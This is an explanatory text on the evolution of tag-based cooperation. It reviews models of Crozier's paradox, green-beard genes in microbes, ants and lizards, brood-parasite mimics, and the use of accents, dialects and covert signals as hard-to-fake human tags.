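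Without mutation, structure may only delay the loss of tag variety. On the eight-tag grid, clusters grew and variety fell over time, though less so on a larger grid. When helping was costly, one type often took over the grid, sometimes after more than 5,000 generations. Scott and colleagues excluded tag mutation from their main model because it can keep tags varied even while selection is removing them, and they wanted to know whether selection alone could preserve the variety.

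### Leaving a partner that does not match

In that model, let a be the probability that an agent leaves a partner with a different tag to try another, and q the probability that any one partner matches. The agent's overall chance of finding a match is then

q / (1 − a(1 − q)).

In the red and blue example with 80% reds, the results are as follows.

| Probability of moving on (a) | Reds that find a match | Blues that find a match |
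|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Earlier models, including Rousset and Roze's, in effect set a at zero. When a is 1, common tags no longer get extra help, and mimics can rescue rare tags as Grafen proposed. Each tag's average payoff is then 0.2 times the share of its agents that help, so blue spreads as soon as a larger share of blues than reds help. This is likely to happen because relatives make up 62.5% of a blue agent's matching partners but only 29% of a red agent's, so mimics can invade the reds but not the blues. Blue loses this protection as it becomes common.

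The model assumes very large groups and weak selection. Under these conditions, variety lasts only if agents are very likely to keep searching. In small groups, an agent with a rare tag may have nobody to find, but the conclusions mostly held in simulations that allowed for this.

Variety can last even when searching has a high cost. When a was 0.999 and each move cost 0.0009, variety lasted in more than half of the conditions under which it lasted with unlimited search at no cost. At those settings, an agent with an extremely rare tag and almost no relatives nearby would incur a total search cost of about 0.9, nine times the cost of helping.

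Scott and colleagues argue that many birds and mammals that raise young cooperatively can search in this way, but they also call for researchers to measure how often animals meet potential partners before helping. The explanation is therefore plausible for these species but largely untested. Scott's later comparison of simple and complex models, *Crozier's paradox and kin recognition*, concludes that repeated encounters are the only known solution that produces reliable and highly cooperative kin discrimination without restrictive assumptions.

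### Disease

Crozier's own solution was a tag with a second function that favours rare variants. Disease resistance is the usual candidate, because parasites adapt to common hosts. The advantage of being rare must then outweigh the extra help that common tags receive. In Rousset and Roze's model, its strength must exceed approximately

(b − c) × h × Nm/(1 + Nm),

where h is the share of helpers, N the size of each group and m the migration rate. With groups of six and 10% migration, this is 0.375(b − c) when everyone helps. More valuable help thus requires stronger selection from disease. Helpers may also spread while they are few and then eliminate the variety as h rises.

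Scott, Grafen and West (2023), in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, showed that parasites don't always favour rare tags. In their model, an agent's chance of infection equals the share of the population that had its tag a set number of generations earlier. If parasites adapt slowly, they are still attacking a tag that used to be common while another spreads unchecked. Variety at the resistance gene lasted only if parasites adapted quickly and did moderate or severe harm. When harm was severe, even a modest delay caused swings in tag frequency large enough to eliminate tags.

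Using a resistance gene for recognition can also make a population more vulnerable to disease, because helping favours common variants. If parasites adapt immediately, ten equally common variants give an average infection risk of 10%. With only two variants, held by 80% and 20% of the population, the average risk is 68%.

Agents in the model could avoid this disadvantage by evolving to use a different gene for recognition, one with no effect on disease. When agents were very likely, but not certain, to keep searching, variation in the resistance gene could help this second gene become varied too. Agents could reliably identify relatives by the varied resistance gene, which allowed helping to spread. Rare variants of the second gene tended to occur in helpers, so they spread along with helping. The second gene could then replace the resistance gene in recognition, and the resistance gene would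 function only in defense against parasites.

The evidence that animals use resistance genes as tags is weaker than it once seemed. Several studies had pointed to the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), a highly varied group of immune genes, but most had not ruled out other genes that relatives also share. Green and colleagues varied the candidate genes in house mice separately from overall relatedness and found that the mice recognised kin by a urinary protein, not the MHC. Disease selection for rare MHC variants is also hard to show in the wild. *Twenty years of tuberculosis-driven selection*, a study of meerkats, notes that earlier evidence came from experiments on short-lived animals such as mice and fish, or from samples taken at a single time.

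### Choosing a mate with a different tag

Animals that help partners with the same tag may prefer mates with a different one, which reduces inbreeding and gives rare tags an advantage. In *Crozier’s paradox revisited*, Holman, van Zweden and colleagues (2013) simulated 10,000 individuals in patches of six. There were five possible tag variants, and each individual had two copies of the tag gene. When mating was random in one run, one variant after another spread with the helping gene, attracted mimics and collapsed. When individuals chose mates with different tags whenever possible in another run, several variants lasted at roughly equal frequencies. But the benefit to the recipient (b) was also six times the loss to the helper (c) in the first run and only three times in the second, so these two runs alone do not isolate the effect of mate choice.

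In their wider set of simulations, if helpers required both copies to match, choosing unlike mates did not preserve variety unless such pairs also had more surviving offspring. The runs described above gave these pairs a large bonus of six extra offspring, as many as a pair would have had in total if no one helped. A looser rule, under which one shared copy was enough, could preserve a fair amount of variety without any bonus, because a rare variant could benefit from the help that a common variant in the same body attracted. However, helpers under this rule also helped non-helpers more often, so helping needed a higher b/c to spread.

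Holman and colleagues found many species that use inherited cues both to choose mates and to decide how to treat others, but little direct evidence that mate choice keeps those cues varied. Some recognition genes do also have a role in mating. In the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, eleven known genes determine whether two individuals can fuse permanently. One of them is also the mating-type gene, and selection on mating keeps it varied.

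The sea squirt *Botryllus*, the sort of marine invertebrate Crozier had in mind, gives more direct evidence. One gene controls whether neighbouring colonies fuse. In laboratory crosses, offspring with two different variants of this gene had higher fitness than siblings with two identical ones, an advantage that can keep several variants in a population. Rousset and Roze, writing in 2007, cite this as a demonstration of the outside selection Crozier predicted, though its cause was then unknown.

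## What do green beards and mimics in nature show?

Biologists have found several genes that fit Hamilton's description of a green beard, in amoebae, yeasts, bacteria and ants. The mimics that theory predicts are harder to find. In most of these organisms, the non-helpers that researchers have tested also lack the mark. One mutant amoeba keeps the mark but doesn't help, and it hardly reproduces without helpers around it. Successful mimics are much more common between species, as when a cuckoo lays an egg that looks like its host's.

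### Four kinds of green beard

Gardner and West point out that carriers of a green beard can harm non-carriers instead of helping one another. Carriers may also treat everyone alike, if their behaviour affects carriers and non-carriers differently. These two distinctions give four kinds of green beard. In the table, p is the share of carriers in a well-mixed population, a is what the attacker loses by attacking, and d is the damage to the victim.

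| What carriers do | Example | Spreads if | Ratio needed when 10% are carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help only carriers | Adhesion genes in amoebae and yeast | b/c > 1 | 1 |
| Give help that only carriers can use | A plasmid in the bacterium *Agrobacterium* | b/c > 1/p | 10 |
| Harm only non-carriers | Queen-killing in fire ants | d/a > (1 − p)/p | 9 |
| Harm everyone, but carriers are immune | Bacterial toxins | d/a > 1/p | 10 |

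The *Agrobacterium* plasmid, a small ring of DNA, enters plant cells and makes them produce a food that only bacteria with the plasmid can digest. Dawkins described this bacterium a few pages after writing that green beards would not exist, apparently without noticing the connection. A gene can also spread by making its carriers harm individuals that are less likely than average to have it, because the victims' deaths leave more room for carriers.

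Only the first kind can spread from a single carrier in a well-mixed population. The others need local groups where carriers are already common. If large groups exchange an average of one migrant per generation, the ratios in the last three rows fall to about 4, 3 and 4, no matter how rare the gene is overall.

A successful green beard is also hard to detect. Once every individual carries it, carriers have no one to refuse or attack, so their helping looks indiscriminate. Gardner and West suggest this is one reason most known examples come from microbes, in which researchers can delete a gene and watch how other cells treat the mutant.

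Such experiments also show which non-helpers can arise. A mutant that keeps the beard but stops helping does better than the helpers, so a green beard is secure only if mutations that stop the helping nearly always remove the beard too. Gardner and West think this is most likely in microbes, where the link between a gene and its effects is simpler.

### Amoebae that build a stalk

The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as separate cells until its food runs out. The cells then gather into a single structure. About 80% become spores, and the other 20% die forming a stalk that helps the spores disperse. Different strains can join the same structure, so a strain that contributes fewer cells to the stalk gains at the others' expense.

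The amoeba's *csaA* gene codes for a surface protein that sticks to copies of itself on other cells. The same molecule is therefore both the mark and the means of recognizing it, as Haig had proposed. In 2003, David Queller and colleagues mixed normal cells with cells that lacked the gene. The cells without it cheated by contributing less to the stalk. But on soil, where cells have to hold on to one another to reach the structure, many of these cheaters were left behind.

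These cells were not mimics, since they had lost the mark too. The *csaA* gene hardly varies in nature, so wild amoebae cannot use it to tell strains apart. Sticking together also does not determine which cells die. Mutations in other genes, such as *fbxA*, can keep cells out of the stalk, and a cell with such a mutation and a working *csaA* gene would be a mimic.

Two neighbouring genes in the same amoeba allow a better test. *tgrC1* codes for a surface protein that acts as the mark, and *tgrB1* codes for the receptor that detects it. Both genes vary widely between strains, and Gruenheit and colleagues had linked this variation to patterns of cooperation. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) altered the receptor without changing the mark.

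They first used a mutation that keeps the receptor active even without a matching mark. When they mixed these mutants with an equal number of normal cells, the mutants gathered where the stalk forms, and the normal cells produced about 24% more spores than they did alone. The mutants' own spore production did not fall significantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that helping benefits the partner than that it harms the helper.

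The researchers then deleted the receptor. The resulting cells still had the mark but could not respond to it, which makes them mimics in the strict sense. When mixed with normal cells, these mimics mostly stayed out of the stalk and produced over seven times as many spores as they did alone, while the normal cells produced 24% fewer. The mimics could exploit only cells with the same variant of the mark. When the researchers also deleted the mark, the exploitation stopped.

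But these mimics did not outcompete their victims. Fewer than 3% became spores when they developed alone, and even in an equal mixture they produced no more than half of the spores. A mimic in the donation game always scores higher than a helper because refusing to help has no disadvantage there, whereas in the amoeba refusing has a large disadvantage because the receptor is also necessary for normal development. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues suggest that selection removes such mutants whenever they develop among their own kind, and the mutations they studied do not appear in the wild strains that researchers have sequenced.

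The amoeba is therefore protected against mutations that destroy the receptor, but perhaps not against subtler ones. A cell that developed normally but still avoided the stalk would be much closer to the mimic in the models.

### Yeast cells that clump

The *FLO1* gene makes yeast cells clump together by coding for a protein that grips mannose, a sugar on the walls of neighbouring cells. In *FLO1 Is a Variable Green Beard Gene that Drives Biofilm-like Cooperation*, Smukalla, Caldara and colleagues (2008) found that more than 100 times as many cells survived peroxide or an antifungal drug when they were clumped, partly because the outer cells shielded the inner ones.

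Clumping also has drawbacks. Producing the protein slowed growth by 3% in a laboratory strain and 1.5% in a wild one, even when the researchers added mannose to keep the cells apart. When the cells did clump, they grew less than a quarter as fast as loose cells, probably because little food and oxygen reached the inside.

In mixtures with non-producers, fewer than 1% of the producers stayed loose, while most non-producers did. Repeated treatment with the antifungal drug raised the producers' share. To check that this single gene was responsible, Smukalla and colleagues inserted it into another yeast species that does not normally clump. Producers from the two species clumped together in equal numbers and left out most of the non-producers, even though the non-producers were much more closely related to one of the two groups of producers.

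The exclusion was far from complete, as 32% of the cells in the clumps were non-producers in an experiment with wild strains. The protein grips mannose, which every yeast cell has, so non-producers could join without counterfeiting anything. They were not pure free riders, because they made up almost all of a clump's outermost layer, where they were exposed to the chemicals and shielded the producers inside.

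Belpaire, Pešek and colleagues (2021), in *Permissive aggregative group formation favors coexistence in yeast*, measured how firmly the cells stick together by pulling pairs apart. Separating a producer from a non-producer took about 55% of the force needed to separate two producers, and separating two non-producers took about 7%. Non-producers can therefore get into clumps but are easier to dislodge than producers.

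The researchers used these measurements to simulate clumping in a moving liquid. Faster flow broke the weaker bonds and excluded more non-producers, but it also made the clumps smaller and so less protective. Relatedness within the clumps stayed below 0.3 at every speed. Producers gained most when they were fairly rare, because only clumps with many producers held together. When producers were common, non-producers had plenty of places to attach. Experiments in shaken tubes also found that producers gained most when fairly rare. In the simulations, when production slowed growth by 3%, the two types could coexist under a wide range of conditions.

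Smukalla and colleagues reported that the drug gradually eliminated the non-producers. The two results are compatible because a strong drug gives clumped cells a very large advantage, whereas Belpaire and colleagues considered many strengths of selection. They also simulated producers that did not grip non-producers. Cooperation was then safer once established but harder to start, because the first few producers could form only very small clumps. Some tolerance of non-producers may therefore help a green beard become common.

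Fission yeast, a very distant relative, evolved a similar system independently. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, found that acid activates the yeast's *gsf2* gene, which codes for a protein that binds a different sugar. After 36 hours in an even mixture of cells that produce the protein and cells that don't, producers made up more than 80% of the clumped cells and less than 20% of the loose ones. Non-producers still did some harm, since producers reached less than half the density they reached alone. But when non-producers started at 1% of cells, their share stayed about the same in ordinary conditions and fell in acid.

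Eight of 36 wild strains had a broken copy of the gene, so non-producers exist in nature as well as in the laboratory. These strains lack the protein that acts as the mark, so Wu and Han do not count them as falsebeards. They argue that a true falsebeard would have difficulty evolving because one gene provides the mark, the recognition and the help. Their comparison of two working variants offers some support. Cells with the less effective variant were less common in clumps and survived acid less well, so a weaker protein protected its own bearer less.

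Some proteins avoid the yeasts' leak by binding only to proteins like themselves. Another yeast gene, *FLO11*, codes for one of these. *Kin discrimination in social yeast is mediated by cell surface receptors* describes such proteins as particularly suitable for recognition because they always bind to partners with the same gene. The bacterial receptor TraA works similarly. According to *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors*, cells with matching variants fuse their outer membranes and share resources. A cell without TraA would be excluded, but a cell that kept it could still take more from the exchange than it contributed.

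### Ants that kill queens

Some colonies of the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, have one egg-laying queen and others have many. The ants carry a gene, *Gp-9*, with two variants, B and b. Keller and Ross (1998) found in *Selfish genes* that workers in colonies with many queens kill queens that lack b. Ants with two copies of b die young, so the egg-laying queens in these colonies all have one copy of each variant.

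Keller and Ross removed young queens from their colonies for three days, then returned them. Workers attacked 61% of the BB queens that were 7–10 days old and ten of the eleven that were 11–14 days old. They attacked none of the 618 queens with at least one b allele. In a separate test in which the researchers did not intervene, all 50 attacked queens died within 15 minutes.

The mark is an odour. Workers that Keller and Ross rubbed against BB queens met much more aggression from their nestmates than workers rubbed against Bb queens, and four of the ten died. Attackers were also more likely to carry b. About 79% of the workers around attacked queens had it, against 66% around queens that were left alone. The true difference could be larger, because the workers crowded together and Keller and Ross could not collect only the attackers. For the same reason, they could not tell whether non-carriers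 also attacked.

Dang, Cohanim and colleagues (2019) report in *Has gene expression neofunctionalization in the fire ant antennae contributed to queen discrimination behavior?* that in fire ant colonies with several queens, workers with and without the variant kill queens that lack it. In colonies with one queen, where no worker has the variant, workers reject any additional queen, whatever her genes. How a worker treats a queen therefore depends on the worker's colony as well as the worker's genotype. The killing still favours the variant, but it does not fit the original idea of a gene that makes only its carriers discriminate.

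The variant belongs to a "supergene", a block of about 600 genes that ants inherit together because its two versions rarely recombine. *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* cites Hamilton's view that a green beard might need "something like a supergene". *A Comprehensive Account of the Breeding Systems of the Fire Ant* concludes that the block affects many aspects of breeding besides the number of queens. *Unexpected patterns of segregation distortion at a selfish supergene* examines another way one version could spread, which is that parents pass it on more often than the other. Killing queens may therefore be only part of why the variant persists.

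A mimic in these colonies could be a queen that smelled like a carrier without being one. Keller and Ross found no sign of one, since workers killed every fully mature BB queen in further tests. The lack of recombination makes such a queen unlikely, because she could not easily inherit the odour without the rest of the block. A worker that carried the variant but spared queens without it would also be a mimic, and she would be harder to notice because her nestmates would still kill those queens.

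The green beard remains visible in fire ants because two copies of the variant are lethal, which keeps it from taking over completely. Otherwise, all queens might eventually carry it, and workers would not attack any of them.

### Lizards with blue throats

The side-blotched lizard is a harder case for the theory because its mark and its behaviour depend on genes in different parts of the genome. Males with blue throats recognise one another and form pairs to guard their mates. According to UC Santa Cruz's account of research by Barry Sinervo and colleagues, both partners benefit in years when aggressive orange-throated males are rare. When orange males are common, one blue male takes most of their aggression, which protects his partner.

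This evidence comes from observation and genetic analysis, without the gene deletions that are possible in microbes. Sinervo called it the first comprehensive genetic evidence of a green beard in a vertebrate, but stressed that many genes across the genome were involved. Gardner and West, who accept the example, explain that strong selection keeps the colour and the behaviour together even though mating can separate them.

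Blue-throated males that do not cooperate should therefore arise regularly. They would lose their own share of the benefits in years when orange males are rare, which may be enough to keep them uncommon. But in other years, a blue male would do better by accepting his partner's protection and never returning it. Measuring how often such males occur and how many offspring they have would test the theory better than showing that the pairs exist.

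### Mimics from other species

Brood parasites leave their eggs for other animals to raise. The common cuckoo, for example, lays eggs that often closely resemble those of its host, such as a reed warbler. The newly hatched cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, so the warbler parents lose their whole brood and spend weeks feeding the cuckoo.

Hosts can protect themselves by throwing out eggs that look wrong, but they sometimes throw out their own. Suppose a warbler has four eggs, and a cuckoo removes one and replaces it. If the warbler accepts the new egg, she loses the other three. If she rejects odd-looking eggs, she saves those three but also discards one of her own in a tenth of the nests that cuckoos have not visited. With q as the share of nests that cuckoos visit, rejection pays if

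3q > 0.1(1 − q),

which means that q must exceed about 3%. If better mimicry makes her miss half of the cuckoo eggs and make mistakes in 30% of the other nests, the threshold rises to about 17%. A good mimic thus makes recognition less worthwhile as well as less accurate.

Hosts can reduce these mistakes by laying more distinctive eggs. Village weavers in Africa lay eggs that vary greatly between females but little within a clutch, so a parasitic cuckoo's egg is easier to notice. In 2005, David Lahti reported that the eggs of weavers introduced by people to two islands without this cuckoo had come to vary less between females and more within clutches. This is what one would expect if parasites had maintained the original pattern.

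Some hosts also recognise the chicks. Naomi Langmore and colleagues found in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about two in five nests that contained a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, and every nest that contained a chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses this host less often. Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues later found that fairy-wren mothers call to their eggs, and that the chicks learn part of the call and repeat it when they beg for food. Parents use this part of the call to tell their own chicks from cuckoos.

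Ants recognise their nestmates by a mixture of waxy chemicals on the body. Some parasites make a similar mixture, others pick it up by touching their hosts, and some carry so little scent that the ants do not notice them. The caterpillar of the Alcon blue butterfly has surface chemicals similar to those of certain red ants, which carry it into the nest and feed it, often neglecting their own young.

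David Nash and colleagues found in 2008 that the closer this chemical match was, the more easily the caterpillars exploited a colony. One host species had genetically distinct populations, and its chemistry varied from place to place in a way that suggested an arms race with the butterfly. They found no such pattern in another host, whose populations interbreed freely, perhaps because ants from places without the butterfly keep diluting any local change in odour.

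Like the mimics in the models, these parasites display a mark, receive help and give none. Unlike red mimics and Shutters and Hales's strong cheaters, they do not compete with their hosts for places in the next generation, because they belong to a different species. This is true even if a cuckoo, for example, has more young than a warbler.

Even when a cuckoo's disguise is perfect, warblers do better by feeding chicks than by feeding none. If cuckoos visit a fifth of the nests, pairs that feed whatever hatches can still raise their own young in the other four-fifths, while pairs that feed nothing raise none.

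The selection parasites impose is on the mark. A host with unusual eggs or odour is harder to imitate, so rare marks have an advantage, as a solution to Crozier's paradox requires. Parasites of the same species as their hosts fit the models better, because wasps that lay eggs in one another's nests compete for the same places, and their young can inherit both the parasite's behaviour and whatever cues the hosts might use to detect it.

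## What makes a tag hard to fake?

Sigmund points out that cheats have every incentive to acquire whatever tag helpers use. A tag therefore protects helpers from mimics only if it is a greater burden for a mimic than for a helper. A large burden isn't enough by itself, because helpers have to bear it too.

### What a costly tag changes

In the earlier population of 40 red helpers, 20 red mimics and 40 blues, wearing red did not lower an individual's payoff. In the table, it lowers the payoff from each meeting.

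| Who pays to wear red | Helpers' payoff | Mimics' payoff | Blues' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Everyone, 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Everyone, 0.37 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Only mimics, 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Only mimics, 0.45 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Helpers 0.10, mimics 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 |

If being red lowers every red agent's payoff by the same amount, mimics keep their lead of 0.06. A reduction between 0.34 and 0.40 can even drive out helpers instead of mimics, because helpers would do better to give up red while mimics would still benefit from it.

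If only mimics bear the cost, any cost above 0.06 puts them behind helpers. But mimics still do better than blues unless the cost exceeds 0.40, so below that level blues gain by turning red. As more blues turn red, mimics gain on helpers. A cost of 0.08 keeps mimics behind helpers when 60% of the population is red, but not when more than 80% is. To keep them behind at any share of reds, the extra cost to mimics must be at least c, or 0.10.

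People often acquire a mark once and then use it many times. Suppose helpers grow up with red, while a mimic gives up 6 points to learn to wear it. If the population stays the same, the mimic is 2 points worse off than a blue after 10 meetings, breaks even with the blue after 15, and overtakes the helpers after 100. Such a mark therefore deters visitors much more than it deters people who plan to stay.

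An initiation that everyone must complete works in a similar way. If each member gives up 6 points to complete it, a helper who stays for 100 meetings ends up with 28 points, and a mimic who leaves after 10 has a net loss of 2. However, a mimic who stays for 100 meetings ends up with 34.

### Dialects that are free to copy

Nettle and Dunbar (1997), in *Social Markers and the Evolution of Reciprocal Exchange*, simulated dialects as tags. Each of their 100 agents had a dialect of six numbers, and all dialects were the same at first. Agents mostly met others who lived nearby and could give them gifts. Each gift cost the giver 1 unit of wealth and was worth 2 to the recipient. Helpers gave only to agents whose dialect matched theirs in at least five of the six numbers. They adopted the dialect of anyone who gave to them, and in 1% of exchanges one of their numbers changed at random. Groups with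 distinct dialects soon formed.

These dialects kept out free riders that did not copy them, as long as each generation lasted at least 1,000 rounds. Free riders did very well at the start of a generation, when dialects were still too similar to tell apart, but later received almost nothing. But five helpers could displace 95 free riders only if the helpers first lived close together and settled their offspring beside them. When generations lasted 1,000 rounds, helpers had to keep doing this until there were about 55 of them.

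Nettle and Dunbar then introduced mimics, which copied the dialect of anyone who gave to them but never gave anything themselves. Five mimics were enough to displace 95 helpers. Mimics spread less easily than free riders did among agents without dialects, because a copied dialect worked only with those who spoke it. Helpers could reliably resist mimics only when dialects changed in about half of all exchanges, much faster than real speech changes.

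Nettle and Dunbar considered speech a good social marker because it is "inseparable from the person and relatively difficult to falsify". In their simulation, however, a mimic can speak a new dialect perfectly after a single gift. The simulation therefore shows what happens when copying a dialect takes no effort. Whether real dialects are good social markers depends on how hard they are to copy.

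### Learning an accent early or late

In their reply to Roberts and Sherratt, Riolo and colleagues similarly suggested that mimics might often invade groups with easily copied tags, but that language or accent might be difficult to copy. Cohen (2012) develops the case for accents in detail in *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans*. She responds to Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, cultural evolution researchers who had dismissed cultural tags as too easy to fake, writing that "talk is cheap and so is hair dye".

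Cohen agrees that hair dye, badges, body paint and clothes are easy to fake, but argues that accents are different. Children acquire an accent with no extra effort as they learn to speak, whereas adults find it very hard to pass as natives in a new one. Linguists disagree about whether the ability to learn a language naturally ends at a certain age, but Cohen argues that this matters little here. Even if adults can eventually lose a foreign accent, they need long immersion to do so, which is far too much effort for a stranger who wants only a few favours before moving on.

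People seem to use accents in this way. Nettle and Dunbar cite several experiments in which strangers were more cooperative towards someone who spoke a language variety they valued. In another experiment, Welsh speakers broadened their accents when an aggressive English experimenter challenged them, and some began switching into Welsh. They could strengthen their tag at once, while an outsider would have needed months or years to learn to do the same.

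But an accent is hard to acquire only for people who grew up elsewhere, including those who want to help, so it doesn't screen out natives who never help. Something else, such as the clustering of relatives on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, has to keep these native mimics from spreading.

Adults can also develop a shared way of speaking by spending time together. In *An experimental study of social selection and frequency of interaction*, Gareth Roberts had participants play an anonymous economic game while exchanging messages in an invented "alien language". Those who interacted often enough with their team-mates could use linguistic cues to identify themselves. Because this kind of tag depends on participation rather than birthplace, newcomers can acquire it, and so can a mimic who is willing to take part for long enough.

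### Can listeners hear a fake?

An imperfect imitation helps a mimic only if listeners don't notice its faults. To find out how often listeners notice, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) recorded speakers of seven accents from the UK and Ireland for *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*. The speakers then imitated short sentences in one another's accents, making two attempts at each. The researchers mixed the best imitations with an equal number of genuine recordings. The recordings averaged about two seconds.

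Listeners were right in 62% of 12,290 judgements, when guessing would have produced 50%. The table gives the range that has a 95% probability of containing each group's true success rate. Received pronunciation is the accent often regarded as standard British English.

| Accent | Native listeners | Other listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 66–85% | 48–71% |
| Northeast England | 66–84% | 52–73% |
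| Belfast | 68–83% | 59–76% |
| Dublin | 62–80% | 46–68% |
| Bristol | 50–75% | 48–70% |
| Received pronunciation | 51–67% | 42–64% |
| Essex | 50–70% | 52–73% |

Native listeners had a clear advantage in Glasgow, Dublin and northeast England. Goodman and colleagues suggest that long histories of tension with southeast England made people in these places and Belfast more alert to outsiders. However, the experiment had few native listeners for some accents and did not measure tension.

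Goodman and Foley (2025) repeated the test online with 2,033 people, most of them in the United States. Listeners who spoke one of the seven accents were right about 64–71% of the time, and everyone else about 50–57%. Listeners from Glasgow, Dublin and Belfast again did well, while speakers of received pronunciation did no better than people who spoke none of the accents. Goodman and Foley conclude that the difference comes from the listeners, not from how hard each accent is to fake. But speakers of the seven accents judged only recordings of their own accent, so some of the difference could come from the recordings. In the 2024 study, outsiders also seemed to do better with Belfast recordings than with received pronunciation.

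These experiments probably underestimate how well people detect fakes in conversation, because listeners heard only a few words from the most convincing imitators. Goodman and colleagues cite work on asylum tests in which native Syrians correctly judged whether speakers were Syrian about 90–100% of the time. But listeners in the accent experiments knew that some voices were fake, and a person helping a stranger may not be suspicious at all.

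### Checks and punishment

Even unreliable checks can leave mimics worse off than helpers. Suppose the red helpers refuse anyone they suspect of being a mimic, and judge both mimics and helpers correctly 62% of the time. In the population with 20 mimics, a mimic's payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.15, because most helpers now refuse it. The helpers' payoff also falls, from 0.34 to 0.22, because they refuse more than a third of their fellow helpers, but it is now higher than the mimics'.

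Their judgement has to be right more than about 54% of the time for this to work. Native listeners in the accent experiments generally did better than that, while people unfamiliar with the accents scored close to it. Checks have to be more accurate when helpers are rare. With 10 helpers and 90 mimics, all red, the figure rises to about 68%, because helpers waste more gifts on mimics they fail to spot.

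Punishment can deter mimics further, but it also harms wrongly accused helpers. If helpers still give to every red but suspects pay a fine, and judgements are 62% accurate, a fine of 0.25 is enough to cancel the mimics' lead. At about 0.65, copying red becomes worse than staying blue, but at about 0.90, false accusations make helpers worse off than blues too. If judgements are 90% accurate, a fine of 0.45 deters copying, and helpers remain better off than blues until the fine reaches 3.4.

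Cohen recalls the biblical story in which the Gileadites identified fugitive Ephraimites by their pronunciation of "shibboleth" and killed 42,000 of them. Officials still use speech to investigate where people come from, though she describes such tests as ethically and methodologically problematic. She also notes that researchers usually treat costly signals as a way to police the boundaries of an existing group, which wouldn't explain how cooperation began.

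A speech test would not expose a native mimic, because its accent is genuine. Helpers would need to know whether the mimic had helped. Nettle and Dunbar simulated this kind of check with agents that had no dialects and gave to everyone except those they remembered as having given nothing in return. Five free riders displaced 95 helpers when agents remembered the last five rounds, but the free riders died out when agents remembered 20 or more. This check works against both outsiders and insiders, but it requires agents to remember individuals, which tags were supposed to make unnecessary.

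Checks also take effort. A helper that never checks avoids it but still benefits when others expose mimics, so selection can favour careless helpers until mimics become common again. The fines and refusals in the example take no effort to impose, which makes policing look easier than it would be.

### Signals that outsiders miss

Outsiders can't deliberately copy a signal they don't notice. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) models signals that people with similar norms or tastes understand and others miss. One example is a joke that makes sense only to listeners with certain background knowledge.

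People in the model can signal openly or covertly. An open signal reaches more people, but dissimilar people who receive it start to dislike the sender. A covert signal reaches only similar people, and fewer of them than an open signal does. Everyone else behaves as if there had been no signal. If a tenth of the population is similar to the sender and open signals reach half of all people, 45% of the population will dislike an open signaller. Nobody will dislike a covert signaller, as long as people are neutral towards those they know nothing about.

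Open signals help people find similar partners, so they work better when people can choose whom to work with. Covert signals work better when people must cooperate with whoever is available and a partner's dislike would make this harder. In the model, covert signalling therefore spreads if similar people are rare, being disliked does a lot of harm and people often can't choose their partners.

In *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, Smaldino and Turner extend the argument to identity signals in general. Smaldino and other collaborators also tested it on a large sample of tweets and, according to UC Merced, found that covert political signals were more common when the perceived audience was politically diverse.

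This explains why people might hide a signal from those who would dislike them for it, but not how they could keep out mimics. Smaldino and colleagues assume that the population has already suppressed free riders, and nobody in their model gains by pretending to be similar. If someone could gain this way, a secret password would protect helpers only until an outsider overheard it. A joke that depends on shared knowledge would be safer, because an outsider would have to learn the background as well as the words.

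### Symbols and faces in the laboratory

A mark that anyone can freely copy can also become reliable if nobody benefits from a false one. *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism* (Efferson, Lalive and Fehr, 2008) reports an experiment in which people played in populations of ten, each divided into two halves. In each of 80 rounds, players chose behaviour A or B and a triangle or circle to display, then played with a partner from their own half. In one half, partners earned 41 points each if both chose A and 21 each if both chose B. In the other half, these payoffs were reversed. Partners who chose different behaviours earned 1 point each.

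Players did not know which half they were in, and each round one player from each half moved to the other. They could ask for a partner with their own shape or accept a random one. The shapes meant nothing at first. But players who had just earned 41 points tended to keep both their shape and their behaviour, so chance associations between shape and behaviour grew stronger.

In the last five rounds, 87% of players asked for a partner with the same shape. Only about half did so in a control version, where the experimenters reassigned the shapes at random every round. Players earned an average of 27.5 points per round when they kept their chosen shapes and 20.8 in the control version.

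Players could change shape without losing points, but a false shape brought no advantage. If most circles played B, a player who intended to play A and displayed a circle would probably meet a partner who played B, and both would earn 1 point. But in the donation game, a player with a false shape would receive b without giving anything. The experiment is good evidence that arbitrary marks can come to predict behaviour when both partners want to match, but it doesn't test whether they would keep doing so when people can profit from deception.

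In a second experiment, Efferson and colleagues charged players 1 point each time they got the same-shape partner they had asked for. About 55–60% still asked for a same-shape partner in later rounds, but only 15–25% did when players had to keep their first shape. Those players could not change shape after moving to the other half, so the shapes never became a good guide to behaviour. A mark that is hard to change keeps out copiers, but it also goes out of date. An accent, likewise, may be a better guide to where someone grew up than to the norms they follow now.

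Faces are much harder to copy than shapes, and some experiments suggest that people trust faces like their own. The Independent describes a game by the psychologist Lisa DeBruine in which volunteers saw only a picture of their opponent. They could split a small reward equally or trust the opponent to divide a much larger one. They were much more generous when, without their knowledge, the picture was a computer-made blend that included their own face. Other experiments on facial resemblance have produced less consistent results.

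The players could not copy anyone's face, so the game did not test what mimics would do. But the experimenter faked the resemblance, and the players still responded to it with trust. If people treat a similar face as a sign of kinship, they can evidently be mistaken.

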